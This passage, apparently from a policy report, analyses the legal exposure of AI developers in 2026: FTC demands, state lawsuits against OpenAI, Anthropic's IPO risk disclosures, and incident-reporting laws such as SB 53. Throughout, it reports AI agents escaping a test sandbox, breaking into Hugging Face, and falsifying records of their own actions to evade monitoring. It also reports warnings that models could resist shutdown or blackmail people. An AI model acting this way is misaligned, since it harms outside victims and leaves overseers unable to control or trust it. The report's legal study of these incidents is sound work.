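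The FTC would have a weaker case against a developer that said only that it takes safety seriously, because reasonable people do not treat vague praise as a fact. Publishing the bad result elsewhere helps the company only a little, because the FTC looks at the overall impression, and few customers who see an advertisement will also read deep into a system card.

The test for unfairness, which Congress wrote into the law in 1994, does not require the company to have made any statement. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury. This test fits escaped agents better than the test for deception does. People whose data an agent takes from another company's servers may never have heard of the developer, and could not have protected themselves. The developer might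 answer that testing its models' hacking skills benefits everyone, but a properly sealed test could have provided the same benefit.

The ban protects consumers, but most of the known victims in 2026 were organizations. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers before, but it might still have to show that the break-ins were likely to harm ordinary people, such as users whose passwords the victims stored.

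An incident report can both help and hurt the company that publishes it. Customers who have read it are less likely to be misled by later claims. But the FTC can also use it to learn when employees first saw the problem, then look for reassuring statements the company made after that date. For example, OpenAI's timeline shows that a team saw agents reaching the internet around 26 May 2026. Any promise about containment that OpenAI made to customers between then and its announcement on 21 July would interest an investigator.

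### The FTC's investigation

In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking about its security practices, its handling of personal data and how it developed its models, according to The Indian Express. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions.

The Indian Express reports that the FTC took early steps in its current investigation before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to a person with knowledge of the investigation. If the source is correct, the disclosure cannot have triggered the investigation.

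It probably did affect what the investigators asked for. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials would be of little use if the FTC wanted only to understand the break-ins, so it seems to want to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

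The FTC had confirmed the investigation two weeks earlier. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters it covered the whole industry, including METR. METR sells no chatbot, and the official's reported comments leave unclear whether the FTC suspects it of anything. It is more likely to be useful as a witness. OpenAI had been able to remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and a legal demand could obtain some of what the public did not see. Curi's source said demands to outside AI organizations would follow later.

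The same source said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify about their products. The investigation began on 26 October, the day Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received demands too, but did not name the companies. According to Infobae, as of 4 November the FTC had not brought a case against either company or given a date for the testimony.

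Curi suggests that the focus on Anthropic confirms the company's complaint that the government scrutinizes it disproportionately. The evidence for this is weak, because the FTC's list of recipients is not public and may well include OpenAI's executives.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has indicated how he might respond to a company that blamed its AI. At a Reuters event in September, he said he avoided the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and that nobody blames a tool for doing what a person told it to do. He also said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, Infobae reports. METR, however, had found that agents knew the Hugging Face attack fell outside their assigned tasks. The disagreement may not matter much legally, since a developer could be responsible whether its tool followed careless instructions or ignored careful ones.

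### What the states allege against OpenAI

On the day the FTC sent its document demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. The Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each attorney general sued separately in a court of their own state, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). Some counts give nine states, probably because they include Florida, which had sued in June. Texas followed in late October.

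The eight states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws, which broadly resemble the federal ban, and of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Nebraska also relies on a state law about designing online services for children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The table groups some of the main allegations, including those of Florida and Texas, by the kind of evidence behind them.

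| Allegation | State | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT encouraged young users to kill themselves or gave them fatal advice about drugs | Iowa | Lawsuits by parents |
| ChatGPT was involved in self-harm and violence, including a university shooting | Florida | Users' conversations with ChatGPT |
| OpenAI misled the public into thinking that ChatGPT was safe and suitable for teenagers | Idaho | OpenAI's assurances to the public |
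| OpenAI put profit ahead of its founding promise to benefit humanity | Texas | OpenAI's statement of purpose from 2015 |
| OpenAI's models got onto the internet without permission, hacked other companies and coordinated to deceive people | Kansas | OpenAI's incident reports |

The Kansas allegation relies most directly on what OpenAI disclosed about itself. Attorney General Kris Kobach wrote that OpenAI had "recently admitted to a torrent of instances" in which its models developed dangerous strategies and sometimes carried them out, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Idaho and Texas also quote or describe OpenAI's public statements, but they use its reassurances rather than its admissions.

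The incident reports probably did not cause the lawsuits. Florida sued on 1 June, seven weeks before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 attorneys general had already written to AI companies in December 2025 about at least six deaths allegedly involving chatbots. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Kobach gave another reason for suing in October. He said that more than 150 AI bills were before Congress and that most had not had even a committee vote.

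However, the companies' disclosures seem to have affected what the states want from the courts. The states reportedly want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Arkansas also wants a pause on testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). These measures address dangers that AI companies have themselves described, but they would do little for a teenager who confides in ChatGPT. A judge may think them too remote from a claim about misleading advertising.

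The states can also seek penalties for a first deceptive act, while the FTC usually can't. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, the penalties for 100,000 users would total $1 billion.

Executives' remarks can be useful to opponents even when they admit nothing about a particular product. When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, she quoted Sam Altman telling Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and said the attorneys general refused to accept that. A jury might take Altman's remark to mean that OpenAI expected some harm and went ahead, though it does not prove that ChatGPT hurt anyone in Iowa.

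OpenAI disputes that it was careless. Responding to the Texas suit, a spokesperson said the company had worked with experts to reduce risks and called for policies covering "the entire AI industry - not just one company", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

### What investors have to be told

Consumer law mostly lets a company stay silent about its problems if the silence does not mislead. Securities law requires more disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

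Courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability and its size. Anthropic is expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A 1% chance of losing all of that value would be an expected loss of more than $10 billion, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The public version of 26 October devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages to describe its own risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

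Anthropic warned that its models could "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to keep themselves running, and that models might develop faster than it could evaluate and safeguard them. The company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release, and it told investors that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

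Anthropic also wrote that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business. Curi reports that Anthropic expected the FTC's investigation could be expensive and said it might have to change the design of its models.

Such warnings help protect the company from investors' claims. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the prospectus contained a false statement of a material fact or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error, and the company has few defences. But an investor who lost money after Claude hacked into a bank would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the risk. The law's special protection for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public offering, but courts may still dismiss a claim about a prediction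 if specific warnings came with it.

A warning gives less protection if the danger has already become real. In 2018 Google found that a bug had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue, because a company can mislead people by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

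Anthropic faces a similar problem. CBS News paraphrases its prospectus as warning that models could gain access to other organizations' systems, which Claude had already done. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also cited the recent cybersecurity incidents and the Claude Code espionage campaign of 2025. Anthropic is therefore better protected than Alphabet was, provided it described those incidents accurately and left out nothing important.

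In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down the danger in its prospectus, and mentions existential risk only briefly, because it wants to sound like a normal business. Amodei had said publicly in September that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. An investor could argue that the calmer prospectus was misleading. But Amodei's warning was widely reported, so it would be hard to show that the company had concealed it.

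The prospectus also creates a risk outside securities law, because the FTC, state attorneys general and injured users can compare it with the company's advertising. A developer that tells investors its safeguards may fail will find it harder to defend advertising them to customers as effective. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares, so it will have to describe its risks under the same rules.

### How a warning can prove knowledge

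To win a negligence case, an injured person must generally show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. A company does not have to guard against a danger that a reasonable company could not have foreseen, but its own published warning about that danger largely removes this defence. For example, a developer that has written about its agents breaking into outside systems cannot easily argue to a jury that a later break-in was unforeseeable.

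The injured person still has to prove carelessness and causation, and some warnings help with this much more than others. A statement that AI might one day escape human control does almost nothing to explain why a chatbot gave a teenager bad advice. A test showing that the same model gives such advice to people who mention suicide would be strong evidence, especially if the company released the model without changing it. So the disclosures that most help other developers and regulators are also the ones that most help people suing the company.

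Florida accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT despite knowing it was harmful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state also alleges that the company failed to warn users about self-harm, violence and addiction, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Under product liability law, a product can be defective because the seller did not give reasonable warning of its foreseeable dangers, so a developer can use a warning in its own defence. To be adequate, the warning has to reach the people at risk, in words they can understand, and make clear how serious the danger is. A system card might be enough for a software company whose engineers study it before they install an agent, but it would be of little use to a 14-year-old. It also could not have helped Hugging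 Face, which had not chosen to use the agents that attacked it.

Even an adequate warning does not excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots.

Under US rules of evidence, an injured person generally can't use safety improvements a company made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Many courts do not extend this protection to a company's report on what went wrong. So OpenAI's new safeguards after the Hugging Face attack would probably be excluded from a negligence trial, but its account of the early warning signs might well be admitted.

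### Does this punish candour?

Critics of such cases fear a chilling effect. If an honest report gives opponents dates, admissions and a list of missed warnings, the company's lawyers will advise publishing less next time. Competitors watching the case will draw the same conclusion, even if they haven't been sued.

One view is that these cases punish misleading reassurance. A company that publishes bad results and makes no promises that contradict them gives the FTC little basis for a deception case. The FTC's request for marketing materials fits this view, as does the states' central claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe.

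Two earlier cases also suggest that staying silent about a security problem can worsen a company's legal position. In 2016 hackers stole data from Uber, which kept quiet about the theft while the FTC was investigating its security. The FTC tightened its settlement with Uber after the theft came out, and in 2022 a jury convicted the company's former security chief of obstructing the agency.

The other case concerned SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers used to get into US government agencies in 2020. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in 2023. Security professionals objected that staff would stop writing down weaknesses if the SEC could use their notes. In 2024 a judge dismissed the claims about the company's risk warnings and its first reports of the attack. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a website statement praising the company's security contradicted internal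 findings. He thus drew much the same line between disclosure and reassurance, but only after the company had spent months in court. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025.

The distinction is less clear than its supporters suggest, because a company's admission is often the best proof that its earlier reassurance was false. Kansas used OpenAI's incident reports both to show that the company had misled its customers and to describe dangerous conduct. A candid company can therefore face more evidence against it than a secretive one that made the same promises.

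Silence gives a company limited protection because the FTC and people who sue can demand internal documents. A company that finds a problem and says nothing still has the emails and logs about it, and must also explain why it hid the problem. A company that thinks only about lawsuits would do best not to look for problems or write them down, which would be worse for safety than an unpublished report.

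AI companies have not obviously become less willing to disclose safety problems since the FTC confirmed its investigation. In October Anthropic told the State Department about Claude's visa applications and Philadelphia's police about its false homicide tip, and in November it announced the new attack on encryption standards. But Anthropic was under other pressure to be open, including from the White House and from its plan to sell shares, and there is no way to count the reports that companies decided not to publish.

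Short and Toffel's study of polluters partly supports both sides, because facilities reported more when the EPA offered immunity and also when they had recently faced enforcement.

In AI, the most direct sign of a chilling effect comes from METR, which admitted that fear of discouraging companies from taking part in future investigations had affected some of its editing. The FTC's interest in METR could make that fear worse, because a company that invites evaluators in now has to consider that a government agency may later demand the evaluators' notes.

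## What must AI companies report by law, and what protects them when they do?

In January 2026 California began requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain safety incidents to the state. That July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. New York and Illinois had already adopted the same definition of a reportable incident, in laws that take effect in January 2027.

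### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

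The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same thresholds. The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
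|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incidents |
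| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
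| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The source for the Illinois penalties is Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), which cites the bill. In California and New York, the civil penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but it faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

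The European deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A developer must send a first report within:

- 2 days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

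These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Act itself requires only that the developer avoid undue delay, so missing one of these deadlines does not automatically violate it.

New York and Illinois both try to prevent companies from delaying a report by taking weeks to decide whether they "know" about an incident. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, whatever its managers have concluded. New York's deadline runs from that point "or" from a formal determination, so a company might argue for the later date. California's law refers only to "discovering" the incident.

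A report to California can be short. On the form, the company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was using the model internally. OpenAI's first public statement about Hugging Face contained more than that. A mandatory report would therefore not have answered most of the questions Congress later asked, such as how often agents had reached the internet without permission.

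### Did the Hugging Face break-in count?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

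The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, so their conduct met one requirement for reporting. To be reportable, the event must also fit one of the four descriptions of a critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | Not covered, because nobody was hurt |
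| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Most naturally read, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Not covered, because the known damage was far smaller |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Not covered, although OpenAI did lose control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

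Only the deception clause can cover an event in internal testing that injured no one. It excludes deception "in the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" means deceiving the developer, so the exclusion doesn't cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running.

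The exclusion more clearly covers an example from KQED, in which a researcher in April challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. A developer doesn't have to report that a model evaded its monitoring if the developer asked it to, but OpenAI's agents had no such instruction.

METR found that some of those agents had falsified records of their own actions, which could count as deceiving OpenAI to subvert its monitoring. It is harder to say whether this showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could argue either side. About 700 agents had joined an attack on an outside company, but they were after information about a test, and the falsifications METR found were mostly small.

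At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its findings about the falsified records on 26 August. After that, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is true but doesn't address the deception clause.

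If the clause had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, counting from its discovery on 20 July. Under New York's and Illinois' rules, the deadline would have been 23 July, or perhaps earlier, since staff had seen agents escaping before the attack.

Other definitions might have covered the break-in more easily. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have applied to it. New York's legislature originally listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among the events that could count as a safety incident, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and the legislature replaced the definition with California's before the law took effect.

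The EU's definition of a serious incident does not exclude tests. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in injured no one, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The break-in could still qualify if the agents exposed personal data in breach of EU law, or if the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious enough.

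The code's five-day category for cyberattacks fits the event much better, and would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report it. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition, so a company might dispute whether it had to report an attack that caused none of the listed harms. The Commission holds that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, which would at least defeat the argument that the Act never covers internal tests.

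### What have companies filed?

No company is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report under SB 53. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but that is not the same as filing a report under the law. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission by the end of July, but neither has announced that its briefing was a formal serious incident report.

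The reports are confidential, so the lack of known filings is weak evidence that companies have filed nothing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals. If the office applies the definition to other incidents as it did to the Hugging Face incident, the first report may include few incidents.

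*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later laws, and recommends that California make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Events in the summer of 2026 support that recommendation, because California learned through company announcements and the press of the most important evidence in years about AI agents escaping control.

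### Lying about catastrophic risk

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

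The ban can also cover statements outside the documents that the law requires, such as a blog post, an interview or a chief executive's testimony. California's attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement was likely to affect what consumers bought. For example, a developer could break SB 53 by telling legislators that its agents cannot escape when its logs show that they can, even if no customer heard the claim.

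Exaggerated warnings could break it too. This would be hard to prove, since an executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is stating an opinion about the future. A violation would be easier to prove if a company reported a frightening test result but hid that it had coached the model.

The good-faith exception matters most for quick reports. Anthropic's first explanation of its July break-ins was partly wrong, but the company gave it early and later corrected it. Even if that explanation concerned catastrophic risk, the exception would probably protect Anthropic. A company that left a known error uncorrected would have a weaker defence.

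The ban on false statements makes voluntary reassurance riskier and leaves silence mostly lawful, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say less. But the ban also makes honest statements more credible. In Grossman's model, a rule against lying was enough to make sellers disclose, because buyers could then treat silence as bad news. The effect in AI will be smaller, since outsiders often can't tell what a company knows, and the maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that would have to pay it.

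### How secrecy changes the decision to report

A legal duty to report an incident adds a penalty for concealing it, and confidentiality reduces the damage that reporting does to the company's reputation. The earlier reporting inequality can show how much each matters. Suppose an incident broke no rule, but publicity about it would cost the company $10 million. The company will report the incident if the expected cost of reporting is no more than the expected cost of being caught hiding it.

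| Rule | Maximum penalty for hiding the incident | Chance of discovery needed before the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if the report became public | $1 million | 91% |
| New York, second violation, if the report became public | $3 million | 77% |
| An earlier version of SB 53, if the report became public | $10 million | 50% |
| SB 53, with a 20% chance that the confidential report leaks | $1 million | 18% |
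| EU, yearly sales of $10 billion, if the report became public | $300 million | 3% |

Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. With such a small penalty, companies' willingness to report depends mostly on confidentiality. These figures don't include the cost of any investigation that follows a report, which could easily exceed $1 million.

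CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a records request. Officials can share them with the legislature and the governor, but may redact what companies call trade secrets. So a rival developer that could have prevented a similar accident, or a customer using the same model, might never learn of the incident.

### Can a report be used against the company?

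California's SB 53 does not stop the state from using a company's incident report as evidence against the company. The Office of Emergency Services may send reports to other state agencies and the federal government. In New York, officials must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. Illinois's law requires companies to report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can penalize them under it.

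The exemption from public records requests doesn't stop a court from ordering an AI company to hand over its own copy of a report. The victim of a break-in could therefore still sue, and an agency could still demand the logs. Pilots who report errors to NASA have far more protection than AI companies do, because the FAA may not use their reports in enforcement cases.

Employees have stronger protection than their companies. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an internal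 channel for anonymous reports and give the employee who reported monthly updates on the company's response.

Under SB 53, a covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who sees an agent escape may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still help. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. The *Right to Warn* letter had asked for freedom to raise concerns with the public, but SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to the press.

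Illinois has its own whistleblower protections, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's internal reporting duties as stronger than California's. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Proposals for immunity and shared reports

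Several proposals would give companies more protection in return for information, but they differ in what a company must disclose and what protection it gets.

| Proposal or model | What the company does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes a safety protocol and transparency reports | No liability for mass casualties or $1 billion in damage that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly |
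| RISE Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | Publishes technical documents and adds newly found failures within 30 days | Limited immunity when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use its AI with clients |
| A 2022 federal law on attacks against critical infrastructure | Reports cyberattacks to the government | Regulators can't punish it using information learned only from the report, and courts can't admit the report as evidence |
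| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Shares threats and flaws with other member companies | Private warnings from other members, with no immunity |

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. It is very different from SB 315, the reporting law that Illinois enacted. SB 3444 would reward companies for publishing documents before an accident, whereas an incident-reporting safe harbour would reward them for admitting afterwards what went wrong, which is closer to the EPA's policy for polluters.

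The 2022 law protects the report but leaves the facts open to investigation. If a similar law covered AI, OpenAI could tell the government about an attack without opponents being able to use its report against it in court. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI and demand its logs and emails. Such a rule would also suit the early-warning system that the Super Intelligence Force is building, because companies might otherwise fear that their warnings would reach prosecutors.

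Confidential sharing among companies could spread warnings faster than a government report, but the public and the victims may learn nothing from it. It also requires companies to trust competitors with details of their own failures.

Another proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give the federal government a closer view of how companies use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). State laws already require large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but not to disclose how much of their research AI performs.

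Anthropic has voluntarily published one measure of how far it has automated its research, the share of its code that Claude writes. A standard measure would let officials compare companies and notice if one started to automate its research much faster. Such a measure would be hard to design, because a model can write most of the code while people still make all the important decisions. Companies would also have a good commercial reason to keep the figures confidential, since rivals could use them to judge how fast each developer was likely to progress.

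### The case against immunity

Giving companies immunity when they report accidents may weaken their reason to prevent them. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders $100 million, and a $30 million precaution would lower its chance from 50% to 10%. The precaution prevents $40 million in expected harm, so a company that had to pay for the accident would take it. If a prompt report removed the company's liability, the precaution would spare it only some damage to its reputation.

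Immunity would also shift the loss to the victims. Hugging Face had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents and could not have negotiated a price for the risk. A compensation fund could solve this part of the problem, but if companies paid into it at a flat rate, careful companies would subsidize careless ones.

A company could also wait to report until discovery looked certain, and then claim immunity. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack five days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. A well-designed rule would give less credit for reports that follow someone else's disclosure, and none for incomplete reports.

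Lawsuits also uncover facts that a company's own report leaves out, because the other side can demand documents and question witnesses. Blanket immunity would end many of those cases before anyone outside the company saw the documents. This is a particular problem in AI, where the 2026 reports were weakest on what employees knew and when.

These objections apply much more strongly to immunity for the harm than to protection for the report. Companies need some assurance that an honest account won't become the main evidence against them, and polluters with immunity from prosecution reported more. Protecting the report while leaving the company liable for the harm would give companies that assurance and still penalize carelessness.

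### How company practice became law

The findings in SB 53 are direct evidence that voluntary disclosure shaped the law. The legislature wrote that major AI developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. It also wrote that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, so the law had to require reporting. New York's legislature repeated the passage almost word for word.

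| Earlier company practice | What SB 53 requires | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks from 2023 | A published framework | Large developers must follow it or face a penalty |
| Developers published system cards, sometimes weeks late | A transparency report by the day of release; a system card can serve as one | A fixed deadline |
| Some developers invited outsiders to test models | A description of how far outsiders were involved | No duty to involve any |
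| Some developers announced incidents | Confidential reports to the state | A deadline, but only for a narrow class of incidents |

Some of the overdue system cards of 2025 would have missed the law's deadline for transparency reports. But under the law, a company does not "deploy" a model if it gives others access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and a developer might make the same argument to postpone its report.

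Other parts of SB 53, including the false-statement ban, the quarterly summaries and the whistleblower rules, go beyond what companies commonly did. Legislators dropped some proposals that would have gone further. An earlier version of the bill required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois later passed a law requiring such audits from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the findings.

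The evidence that disclosures influenced legislation concerns safety frameworks and system cards, not the warnings and accidents of 2026. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York had finished amending its law before the summer of 2026. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The attack on Hugging Face began five days later, so it could not have influenced any of the three laws. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to incidents during training and evaluation. The extension would close a gap in the law that OpenAI's own agents had exposed.

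Because SB 53 builds on company practice, it also lets companies decide much of what it requires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in dangerous circumstances, according to KQED. SB 53 allows such changes. A large developer can remove a promise from its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it then no longer has to keep that promise.

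## Are the companies' calls for regulation warnings or attempts to shape the rules?

California's SB 53 lets a large developer drop a safety promise if it publishes the change and gives a reason. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies asked governments for rules that would be harder to avoid. Critics replied that the companies were trying to use regulation to force competitors out of the market.

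### What the companies asked for

The first appeal was *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter asking the US government to help control the pace of AI development. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it after that month's hacking scandal, according to Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026). On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

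Three days later, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's title in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown agents going after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

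He proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. On 30 November he outlined a law with five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, summarizes:

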